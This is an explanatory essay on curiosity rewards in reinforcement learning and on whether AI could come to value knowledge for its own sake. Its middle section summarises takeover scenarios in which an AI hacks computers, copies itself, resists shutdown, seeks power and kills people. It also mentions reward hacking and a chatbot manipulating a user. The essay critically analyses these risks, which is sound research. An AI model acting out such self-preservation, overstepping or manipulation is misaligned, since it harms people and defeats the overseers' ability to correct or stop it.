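# Curiosity, Intrinsic Motivation and Whether AI Could Come to Seek Knowledge for Its Own Sake

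## Rewards, outcomes and drives

In artificial intelligence research, curiosity usually means a reward for finding things out. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program for getting better at predicting its surroundings (Barto, Singh and Lewis, *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*). Researchers have since built agents that earn reward for reaching new places, encountering surprises, or gaining influence over what happens next. They call the approach intrinsic motivation, a term borrowed from psychology.

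People who write about the risks of advanced AI worry instead that a system could come to want knowledge as a by-product of training on ordinary tasks, even if nobody rewarded it for curiosity. Both groups use the words "curious" and "intrinsic", often with different meanings, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The system is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule the agent uses to choose actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network. It is written π(a|o), the probability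 of taking action a after observing o.

Take a robot in a maze. Its observations are camera images, its actions are turns and steps forward, and its reward is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Training looks for a policy with a high discounted return, which is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 0.37 to the return, so a policy that reaches the exit sooner scores higher.

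The reward at the exit is a task reward, meaning a reward for achieving what the designers want done. The literature calls it extrinsic reward. It has an obvious weakness in a large maze, where an untrained policy stumbles about more or less at random and may never see the exit. A long string of zeros gives the algorithm nothing to work with. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the maze as one example of this problem and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before any reward arrives as another. The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, an extra reward that the training algorithm computes from the agent's own experience, such as the novelty of a corridor. The standard form is

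total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β, a number of zero or more, sets how much the bonus counts. Designers typically choose β by hand and leave it fixed, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the right balance can differ between tasks and between stages of training.

A badly chosen bonus can stop the agent from doing its task. Suppose that β is 0.1, that the bonus is 1 at every step and never fades, and that reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever gives a return of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10, while walking straight out gives about 1. The policy that maximises the designers' own objective therefore never leaves the maze. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point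 that a persistent bonus changes the problem and can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the original task. They favour bonuses that fade to zero as the agent comes to understand its environment.

Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards only the result of a task and contains no intrinsic reward. Setting β to zero is necessary but not sufficient, because the task reward can include rewards for intermediate steps. For example, a designer who wants an agent to repair software might reward it for a working program and add a small reward for each file it reads, believing that careful programmers read a lot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help to get it. The reward for each file gives this agent an obvious reason to gather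 information, but it is harder to explain why an agent rewarded only for the working program would do so.

### How language-model agents are made

Most of today's worry concerns language-model agents, which are language models that complete tasks in steps, using tools and reading the results. Developers make them in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a check determines whether each attempt succeeded. For a program, the check is often a set of automatic tests. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make what the model wrote in successful attempts more likely. The loop is the same as the robot's. The observation is the text the model has in front of it,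 including tool results, and the action is the text it writes next, including commands to those tools.

A language model's weights normally don't change after training. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in use as a fixed function from its context, the preceding text, to a probability distribution over the next word fragment. An agent can read a file and act on the contents because they are now in its context. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the function itself between training attempts.

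Pretraining also sets these agents apart from the robot in the maze, which typically starts out knowing nothing. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of writing by and about scientists, detectives, and programmers who explore unfamiliar code. If the finished agent tends to explore, the habit could come from the text, from the rewards, or from rewards that strengthened a tendency learned from the text.

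### Two senses of "intrinsic"

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it rather than for a separate result. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) started from this idea of behaviour engaged in "for its own sake" and tried to give artificial agents something similar. Reinforcement learning researchers then came to use "intrinsic" for a term in the reward formula. The word can now describe either a reward computed inside an algorithm or something an agent values for its own sake, and the two are easy to confuse.

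Even in the computational sense, a reward or motive can be inside the agent without being intrinsic. Barto and colleagues point out that all reward signals arise inside the agent, including the one an animal's brain produces when the animal eats. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a child who might do homework to avoid punishment by the parents, to get a dream job one day, or because the problems are fun. Only the last motive is intrinsic. The wish for a dream job is also inside the child's head, but it makes the homework a means to something else.

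In practice, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in what they are computed from. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes an extrinsic reward as the output of a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. Reaching the maze exit gives a reward of 1 on the thousandth visit just as on the first. A novelty bonus for a corridor does depend on the agent's history, so it shrinks with repeated visits. Barto and colleagues doubt that any sharp line exists in animals, where evolution shaped every reward signal, and propose a continuum instead, which seems right. The distinction is easier to draw in an engineered system, since anyone with the training code can look for the bonus.

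The other sense of the word belongs to the philosophy of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The chain ends when the only answer left is that something just is good. The entry is about what really is good, but the same questions apply to what an agent treats as good. A repair agent reads an error log to find the fault, and it looks for the fault to get the program running. The log has instrumental value for the agent because it helps the agent get something else. If the chain ends at the running program, the program has terminal value, which means the agent values it for its own sake. "Terminal" is the safer word here because "intrinsic" is ambiguous even among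 philosophers. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that they often conflate the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness with the contrast between ends and means.

To say that a machine values something can mean that it will give up other things to get it, even when getting it leads to nothing further. This is a claim about how the machine's policy chooses, and it need not imply that the machine feels anything.

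An intrinsic reward does not guarantee a terminal value in this sense. The reward shapes the policy during training, but designers normally remove it when they deploy the agent, leaving only what the policy has learned. Suppose the unexplored corridors in a training maze were usually dark. A policy could collect most of its novelty reward by turning towards the dark, and it might not seek out unfamiliar corridors in a brightly lit building.

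A terminal value doesn't have to come from an intrinsic reward either. Steinhardt's *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (2023) uses the example of cats. Hunting helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and domestic cats still hunt birds and mice even when they are well fed. Natural selection favored only surviving offspring, but it produced cats that like hunting itself. This is decent evidence that selecting for an outcome can produce a liking for the means to it. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because evolution had millions of years to build reward circuits into brains, and training a policy on task outcomes is a different process.

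Steinhardt calls the cat's hunting a drive, which he defines as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its environment towards some outcome. A chatbot that states a false fact has misbehaved, but if it insists on the fact and keeps trying to persuade a sceptical user, it has something more like a drive. A somewhat narrower definition is more useful for thinking about curiosity, in which a drive is a lasting tendency to pursue something across many situations, including some where doing so serves no further goal.

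### Three things that "curious" can mean

A language-model agent repairing a program that crashes on start-up might find an unlabeled file in the project folder, one the documentation never mentions, and open it. Most people watching would call the agent curious, and they could mean any of three things.

They might mean only that the agent showed curious behaviour, meaning that it did what a curious agent would do. This is all we can establish directly from a record of the agent's commands, and it has many possible causes. The agent may have learned the habit from text in which programmers open strange files. Opening files may often have come before success in training, so that seeing a file now triggers the command to open it. Or the command may have been one of several likely ones and was picked by chance.

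They might instead mean that the agent opened the file because the contents could help. This is instrumental curiosity, and an agent that already had the repair would have no such reason to open the file. Instrumental curiosity depends on the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its goals if it learns something before it acts. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of repairing the program without looking. There is a 20% chance that the file is relevant to the crash. If it is, reading it raises the chance of a repair to 95%, and if not, the chance stays at 60%. The value of the information is then 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.07, or seven percentage points. Opening the file is worthwhile if that gain outweighs the time and effort it takes. An agent that opens the file for this reason is exploring, in the technical sense that it gives up some immediate reward to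 get information.

Finally, they might mean that the agent has terminal curiosity: it wants to know what is in the file just for the sake of knowing. To tell this from instrumental curiosity, we can observe the agent after it has finished the repair, when every test passes and no further work is coming. The information is then of no use to the agent, so one with only instrumental curiosity would leave the file closed, while one with terminal curiosity would still make some effort to open it.

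The two kinds of curiosity can also favour different files. Information gain is how much an observation is expected to change an agent's beliefs about how the world works. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A long technical account of an unrelated machine might carry thousands of bits without helping to fix the crash. A file that records whether one setting is on or off carries at most one bit, but that bit may show how to fix it. An agent that cares only about the repair would choose the settings file, while one that values information for its own sake would have some inclination to read about the machine.

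Real tests are less clear-cut than this. Amayuelas and colleagues want to reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that choose actions because they expect to learn from them. They propose checking whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that serve the task about equally well, and whether the preference disappears when the experimenter removes the agent's curiosity signal. The second check works for an agent with a separate component that produces such a signal, but an agent produced by outcome training may not have one. Its preference could be a terminal value, a habit, or a guess that the knowledge will be useful on some later task. Locking the file would help a little to distinguish these. An agent that opens files only out of habit would probably stop at the lock, whereas one with a drive to know the contents would tend to look for another way in.

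The useful kind of curiosity also does not necessarily arise on its own. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found that language-model agents regularly discovered unexpected, highly relevant information and then ignored it. The kinds can also mix, as they do in people. For example, Oudeyer and Kaplan's schoolchild may both want the good grade and enjoy the mathematics.

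Suppose the repair agent was trained on outcomes, with reward for working programs and none for reading. Instrumental curiosity is easy to explain, because reading the right file leads to more working programs, and so to more reward. Terminal curiosity is harder to explain, because pointless reading uses up steps and discounting reduces the value of delayed reward, so training should if anything discourage it. But that pressure applies only when the agent meets information it has no use for. If nearly everything worth reading in training also helped with the task, an agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake and an agent that wanted it for the repair would have behaved almost identically and earned almost the same reward.

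Steinhardt's *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives* describes a hypothetical case of training going wrong, in which a model learns to gather information for its tasks, develops a general drive to acquire information, and eventually breaks into computers to get more. It is an open question whether training on outcomes alone could produce such a drive, and a separate open question whether the drive would endanger people.

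## Takeover stories in which an AI comes to want knowledge

### A model told to collect physics

In November 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives*, which contains four short scenarios of AI catastrophe. In the first, a successor to the language model GPT-4 comes to want information. It is far better than people at programming, hacking and persuasion, plans about as well as a person, thinks five times as fast, and can copy itself.

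The developers have this model practice looking things up during training, so that it learns to gather whatever helps with its task. As a precaution, they also train it to do this only when a user asks for it or the request implies it. The model acquires a drive to get new information, which such requests can switch on.

After the model's release, a user wonders how much science it can compile and tells it to find everything it can about physics. The model stops after five or ten facts. The user keeps pushing, eventually gets it to search in a loop, and leaves it running for several weeks. By then its context is a long record of gathering information. The model continues the pattern, and its drive to gather more becomes stronger than any of its safety training.

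More computing power would let the model gather information faster, so it breaks into other people's computers and runs thousands of copies of itself. It also breaks into surveillance cameras and messaging servers to get more information. It then works out that people will notice and shut it down, so it disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems to stop them. Steinhardt says only that humanity winning the resulting fight "doesn't feel like a safe bet".

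Steinhardt gives each of his four scenarios a probability between 3% and 20%, but this is the probability that something like it is possible, not that it will happen. He considers none of them likely as written. He ranks the physics story third in plausibility, below one in which business competition makes AI systems ruthless and one in which a government's cyberattack gets out of control, and above one in which terrorists engineer a virus. Systems engineers he consulted expected a large model to run about a thousand times less efficiently on a scattered network of consumer machines than on specialised hardware. They found a version that used data centres more plausible.

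One reader of the post objected that if the model keeps gathering information because it is continuing a pattern, its next step should be another physics query, not breaking into a computer. The reader allowed that small steps might lead from one to the other, but the story does not describe them. Perhaps the pattern is more abstract than a list of queries, since models learn from a great deal of writing about determined people, who tend to try something else when their first method stops working. Even so, the model would have to continue a list of physics facts as if its author were willing to commit crimes for the next one, which seems unlikely. The model's weights also stay fixed during those weeks, so whatever strengthened the drive is in the accumulated text. Restarting the model with an empty context should undo that strengthening, but it would not remove the drive that came from training.

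The companion essay, *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, calls this an unwanted drive, meaning one that nobody explicitly built into the system and that leads to undesired consequences. Steinhardt describes two ways one can arise. In reward hacking, a system pursues the goal it was given at the expense of the goal its designers had in mind. For example, a neural network meant to keep highway traffic moving fast blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway but made traffic worse overall. An emergent drive arises when a system learns a skill as part of a larger task and then uses it where it does not help, as well-fed cats do when they hunt. Steinhardt's examples include Sydney, a chatbot that insisted to a user in 2023 that the year was 2022 and used manipulative tactics to press the point. He suggests that a useful drive to combat misinformation may have combined with manipulation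 learned from text.

The physics model fits the emergent kind best, but imperfectly. The user asked for all the physics it could find, so much of its early searching simply follows a request with no stopping point. The developers also trained the model specifically to gather information. The same drive would be more surprising in a system whose developers had rewarded only finished work.

### Knowledge in *AI 2027*

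*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a much longer scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its successive models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. Knowledge first comes up in the part set in late 2025, where training a model to follow instructions also gives it a basic personality and some "drives". An agent that clearly understands its task is more likely to complete it, so the model learns a drive to understand its tasks. It might also learn drives for "effectiveness, knowledge, and self-presentation", the last of which is a tendency to make its results look as good as possible.

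By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and works as a collective of 300,000 copies. The collective wants to continue doing AI research, to "keep growing in knowledge and understanding and influence", and to avoid shutdown. These goals began to form in its predecessor, Agent-3, which learned in training to pursue things that are useful in almost any situation, such as acquiring information, accumulating resources and impressing people. At first Agent-3 pursued them because it reasoned that they would make it a better assistant. This reasoning used computation and sometimes got in the way, so training almost eliminated it, but the goals remained. Further training left Agent-4 with drives that include "gain knowledge", "curiosity" and "gain power". In the darker of the scenario's two endings, Agent-4 considers how much it could learn if it directed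 the world's industry and science. It designs Agent-5 to gather power on its behalf, AI systems come to run nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

Knowledge matters less to this plot than to Steinhardt's. If Agent-4 had no curiosity, it would still want to continue its research, gain influence and stay running, so most of the story could still happen. In the scenario, individual copies do not mind being switched off, but the collective protects itself and expands for much the same reasons that human organisations do. Doing so helps with everything else it wants, and groups that fail to do it tend to lose out to others.

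The authors call their forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than what follows, because it extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. That confidence shouldn't be extended to the drives, even though the scenario first mentions them in 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also posted part of it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and acknowledged in a footnote there that the passage on drives includes speculation about the inner workings of neural networks. The scenario itself calls its account of how Agent-3 and Agent-4 change "best-guess speculation".

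The choice of Agent-4's goals was also a guess. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sorts the goals an AI might end up with into several groups. One group contains proxies, which are things that went along with reward in training and became goals in their own right. Some proxies are useful for nearly any purpose. For instance, an AI might develop a "curiosity drive" because learning important things is often useful. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave a 50% probability that goals from this group would feature prominently in a system like Agent-3, and Larsen gave 80%. These figures cover the whole group, which also includes hoarding resources, an aversion to repetition, and a fondness for making score counters go up, so they are not probabilities of curiosity alone. They also allow for other goals to be prominent at the same time.

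Lifland was more doubtful about the particular outcome in the scenario. In an August 2026 podcast interview, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), he said the team had forced itself to make a specific prediction and had chosen an AI that adopts generally useful goals as ends in themselves. He recalled, without being sure of the figure, that the team had given this outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

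### The argument in five premises

The two stories are very different in scale, but both depend on roughly the same argument:

1. Information and influence help with most tasks.
2. Outcome training therefore produces behaviour that seeks them.
3. The system comes to value them for themselves.
4. The valuing extends beyond the training tasks.
5. It is strong and long-range enough to set the AI against people.

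All five premises concern what the system does and wants. A successful takeover also requires ability, which both stories assume. Steinhardt's model is a superhuman hacker, and the copies of Agent-4 think roughly fifty times as fast as people.

Some information and some influence help with most tasks. Steinhardt discusses the older idea of convergent instrumental subgoals, aims such as acquiring resources that serve many other aims. On an ordinary task, though, information and influence stop being useful once the work is done. "Influence" can also mean something fairly mild. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that by "gain power" it means becoming able to accomplish a wide set of possible goals, which in technical work might mean securing some extra computer chips.

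Whether outcome training produces information-seeking depends on the tasks. It seems fairly plausible when success often depends on something the agent has to look up, as in much software repair, and less so when the instructions already contain everything it needs. The behavior may still be inconsistent, since the agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often found useful information and then ignored it.

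Much more depends on the claim that the system comes to value information for its own sake. *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* supports it with the idea that skills learned for one purpose carry over to situations where they no longer serve it. *AI 2027* argues that training removes the reasoning about why information is useful because that reasoning uses resources. This explains reasonably well why the reasoning would disappear, but what remains might only be a habit. An experienced driver checks the mirror before changing lanes without thinking about why, but does not come to value looking in mirrors or go searching for one when away from the car. Agent-4 has to make long plans to get more knowledge, and a habit would not lead it to do that.

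Another difficulty, raised by Kokotajlo, is that the goals developers intended would also have earned plenty of reward in training, so it is unclear why an AI would not end up with those. He adds that generally useful goals such as curiosity are rather specific compared with all the other proxies a system might adopt.

An AI could also be dangerous without valuing knowledge for itself. Steinhardt describes a system that aims to maximise a company's profit and might sabotage competitors or take resources by force. Such a system would seek information only as a means to profit, but might still go to great lengths to get it. Someone who rejects the idea that an AI seeking knowledge as a means would come to value it as an end can therefore dismiss the physics story and still worry about the profit maximiser.

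An AI that came to value information for its own sake might do so only within the kind of work that produced this value. A coding agent, for example, might like to understand programs but be indifferent to physics or to anyone's private messages. Kokotajlo describes "if-else" compromises, in which an AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal otherwise. An AI of this kind might search hard for information during a task and show no interest in it afterwards. Kokotajlo and Lifland each put the chance that such compromises would feature prominently at 80%, and Larsen put it at 90%. These estimates count somewhat against a story in which an AI wants knowledge in every situation, although they cover if-else compromises between any of the goals in the forecast.

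Broad training has the opposite effect. OpenBrain trains its models on video games, coding challenges and research, among other things, and a taste for information that helped in all of them would be less likely to stay confined to any one. In Steinhardt's story, the developers restrict information-gathering to cases where a user wants it. The restriction fails when the user keeps the model running for weeks, presumably far longer than it ever ran in training.

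A general desire for knowledge could still be harmless if it were weak or easily satisfied. *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* distinguishes drives that limit themselves, as thirst does after a drink, from drives that can grow without bound, such as ambition. Steinhardt expects varied training to keep most drives in check, because a drive that dominated a system's behaviour would lower its reward. He makes exceptions for drives that switch on only rarely and for those that lose their limits when developers train the system further on a narrower set of tasks. The exception most relevant to curiosity is a drive that might be so consistently useful that training never needs to restrain it, and one of his examples is a drive to model the world.

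That last exception seems too broad for outcome training. Training attempts have to end, and an agent that kept learning about the world indefinitely would never finish its work, so it should learn when it has read enough. The physics model seems to have learned something like this, since it stops after a handful of facts until the user pushes it. A task with no deadline is a harder case, because training may not have taught the system to stop.

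An AI with an unlimited appetite for knowledge could come into conflict with people, because acquiring knowledge takes resources. Steinhardt notes that power helps even with a purely intellectual aim such as discovering new facts about physics, because a more powerful AI can build more experimental apparatus and run more computations. People already use most of the resources it would need, and they can switch it off. A takeover would also require the AI to care more about additional knowledge than about honesty, its instructions and the people in its way, and to plan far enough ahead to act on that preference.

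*AI 2027* gives Agent-4 about as much concern for people's preferences as most people have for those of insects. The AI Futures Project is less sure of this than the story suggests, and states in a footnote that Agent-3 could quite plausibly care about people's well-being to some extent. It also thinks that even modest concern from Agent-4 might have changed the story's darker ending. Others go further and argue that a curious AI would be safe because it would find people interesting.

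## Rewards for novelty, surprise and learning

Whether a curious AI would find people interesting depends on what it is curious about, and researchers who build curiosity into an agent have to specify this with a formula. Most of their formulas reward the agent for one of four things: seeing something rare, being surprised, getting better at prediction, or changing its beliefs. These rewards can produce very different behavior, even though they may sound similar.

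### Four families of bonus

The simplest bonus depends on a count of visits. If the agent has been in a state N times, where a state might be one square of a maze, the bonus is

1/√N

which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics. As Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent's uncertainty about a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

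Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world through a camera or a game screen, because it almost never sees exactly the same picture twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a model that gives every picture a probability, based on the pictures so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a picture just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same picture just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

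N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.01. If a single look doubles it to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen the picture once before. If a look raises it only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. A picture the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if it closely resembles many earlier ones.

Another family of bonuses pays the agent for being wrong. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and its action, and earns more when the prediction is worse. One measure of this is surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. An event with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a squared distance instead:

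bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

Here φ is a list of numbers summarising the next picture, φ̂ is the model's forecast of that list, and η sets the size of the bonus.

Pathak and colleagues point out that an agent trying to predict every pixel would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze. To avoid this, they trained a network to infer from two successive pictures which action the agent had taken between them. The agent then predicted that network's internal summary of each picture instead of the pixels. The leaves give no clue to the agent's action, so training doesn't push the network to include them in the summary.

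Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also reward prediction error. They freeze a neural network with random weights and train a second network to predict its output for the current picture. The output has no meaning, but the second network gets better at predicting it for pictures like those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign that the picture is unfamiliar. Because the agent doesn't have to predict the future, the method is closer to counting how often the agent has seen something than to rewarding surprise.

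Learning progress rewards the agent for becoming less wrong. If eₙ(A) is the agent's error on some event A, and eₙ₊₁(A) is its error on the same event after one more piece of information, the bonus is

eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A)

Schmidhuber proposed this reward in the early 1990s, and Kaplan and Oudeyer took it up in 2007. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber had first rewarded prediction error itself, but that approach soon failed in environments with a lot of randomness.

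The last family rewards information gain. The agent keeps a probability for each way the world might work. If an observation changes the probability of world w from q(w) to p(w), the bonus is

Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. It is zero when the beliefs stay the same. Its average over everything the agent might observe is the information gain it can expect.

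This is probably the closest of the four to what people mean by learning something, but it is hard to compute. An agent would have to keep probabilities over everything its model might be wrong about, which can only be done approximately for a large neural network. Caron and colleagues credit Houthooft and colleagues with the first such bonus for a neural-network agent, in 2016.

The families are mathematically related. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for suitable models of the pictures, the pseudo-count bonus is at least as large as the information gain. But these models describe only which pictures tend to appear, so an agent could gain information in this sense while learning little about what its actions do.

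### Two coins

Two coins can show how these bonuses differ. Suppose an agent knows the first coin is fair. Every toss, from the first to the thousandth, carries 1 bit of surprise. But the agent already knows everything about the coin that could help it predict the tosses, so its beliefs about the coin never change and the information gain is zero.

The second coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the agent doesn't know which. The probability of heads on the first toss is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

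- If the coin lands tails, which has a probability of 0.25, the surprise is 2 bits. The agent now knows that the coin is fair. Its probability for "fair" has gone from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 bit of information.
- If the coin lands heads, the surprise is 0.42 bits. The probability of "fair" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is only 0.08 bits of information.

The expected surprise is therefore 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits, and the expected information is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08 ≈ 0.31 bits. The other 0.5 bits of surprise come from the chance that the coin is fair, because even someone who knows a coin is fair can't predict how it will land.

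Learning progress comes to 0.36 bits if we measure it by how much less surprised the agent would be to see the same face again.

| Bonus | Fair coin, first toss | Uncertain coin, first toss | After many tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count (1/√N for the face that lands up) | 1 | 1 | Fades for both coins |
| Surprise | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | Stays at 1 bit for any coin that is fair |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.36 bits | Fades |
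| Information gain | 0 | 0.31 bits | Fades, and totals at most 1 bit on average |

A surprise-seeking agent offered one toss of either coin picks the one it can learn nothing from. An agent rewarded for information picks the uncertain coin, but after ten heads in a row it is 99.9% sure that the coin has two heads, and further tosses earn it almost no reward. Caron and colleagues proved that information-gain bonuses fade like this in general.

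### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for surprise would have an incentive to keep watching a television that shows static, because each new frame is unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Pathak and colleagues shrank their game screens to 42 by 42 pixels before showing them to the agent. If each pixel in a picture of that size were black or white at random, like the flip of a fair coin, every frame would carry 1,764 bits of surprise.

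Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the only task reward was in the room furthest from the start. Without the television, agents trained on the task reward alone never found it, while agents that also received a bonus for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and an action that changed its channel at random, agents with the bonus learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

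The method of Pathak and colleagues gave little protection here. Their summary of each picture ignores anything unrelated to the agent's actions, which works for leaves in a breeze. But an agent with a remote control causes the noise on the screen, so the screen contains information about its actions.

A trap like this can also arise by accident. Researchers often make Atari games slightly unpredictable by sometimes repeating the player's previous action. In one of these games, an agent rewarded for surprise ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Burda and colleagues explain that the agent could never predict whether one more step at the boundary would take it across, so its prediction error never went away.

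An agent would be just as stuck if the television played a fixed sequence according to a rule too complicated for it to work out. Burda and colleagues list several reasons besides randomness why a prediction can be poor. The model may be too simple, it may lack some of the information it needs, or its training may have gone badly. A prediction error is a good reason to look again only when it comes from a lack of experience.

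### What the bonuses achieved in games

The game with the two rooms was *Montezuma's Revenge*, for years the standard test of exploration. The player searches rooms full of traps for keys and treasure, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In 2016, most published agents scored close to zero and never saw most of the 24 rooms on the first level. The agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained with a pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of them, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

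Two years later, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus, and did worse with a bonus for surprise about what would happen next, scoring only 400. The comparison between the two bonuses is fairly clean, because Burda and colleagues changed only what the agent had to predict.

Even the successful agent rarely finished the first level, which requires a player to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the reward for opening easier ones. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is good enough for deciding whether to touch a particular object, but not for long-term plans. In another game, *Pitfall!*, the agent found no positive reward.

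Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it also often started playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because such moments are hard to reach and so remained rare in its experience. The agent could still collect the bonus for them even though, as far as anyone watching could tell, there was nothing left worth learning about the skull.

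The maze with the television was part of a larger experiment in which Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, with a bonus for prediction error and no task reward. The researchers hid the scores and the signal that a game had ended, since that signal can reveal information about the score. The best version still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent discovered 11 levels. In a version of *Pong* where a curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's software.

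*Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, helps to explain this. As bricks disappear, the pattern of those remaining gets more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise knocks out more bricks and scores points along the way. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues write that death is, for these agents, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

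This is a small example of an agent protecting itself although nobody rewarded it for surviving. It did so because dying in this game did not lead to new places. If it had, the same bonus would have encouraged the agent to die.

The high scores are also due in large part to the games' design. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers use new sights to guide players through the task, so novelty and points tend to go together. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the two didn't go together, and the curious agent did worse than random play.

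### Measuring progress in a noisy world

Rewarding learning progress should solve the noisy-TV problem, because watching static never makes an agent better at predicting it. But in 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

Hou and colleagues proposed one in 2025 and called it Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and its training proceeds in rounds. The other predicts how large the first network's error would have been one round earlier. The bonus is

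predicted earlier error − actual current error

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. In front of a noisy television the two errors are about equally large, so the bonus is close to zero.

They also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the bonus is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They describe the bonus as rising and falling with information gain, but this seems to go further than the theorem, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations earns the larger bonus.

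In one test, the agent saw handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new bonus fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. An earlier method designed to estimate the noise and subtract it took about 400 steps, and favoured the random digits in the meantime.

Hou and colleagues also tested several bonuses on agents driving a simulated car in a valley, and measured how many of the car's possible combinations of position and speed each agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

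| Bonus | Share reached without noise | Share reached with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, as in Pathak and colleagues | 90.9% | 12.8% |

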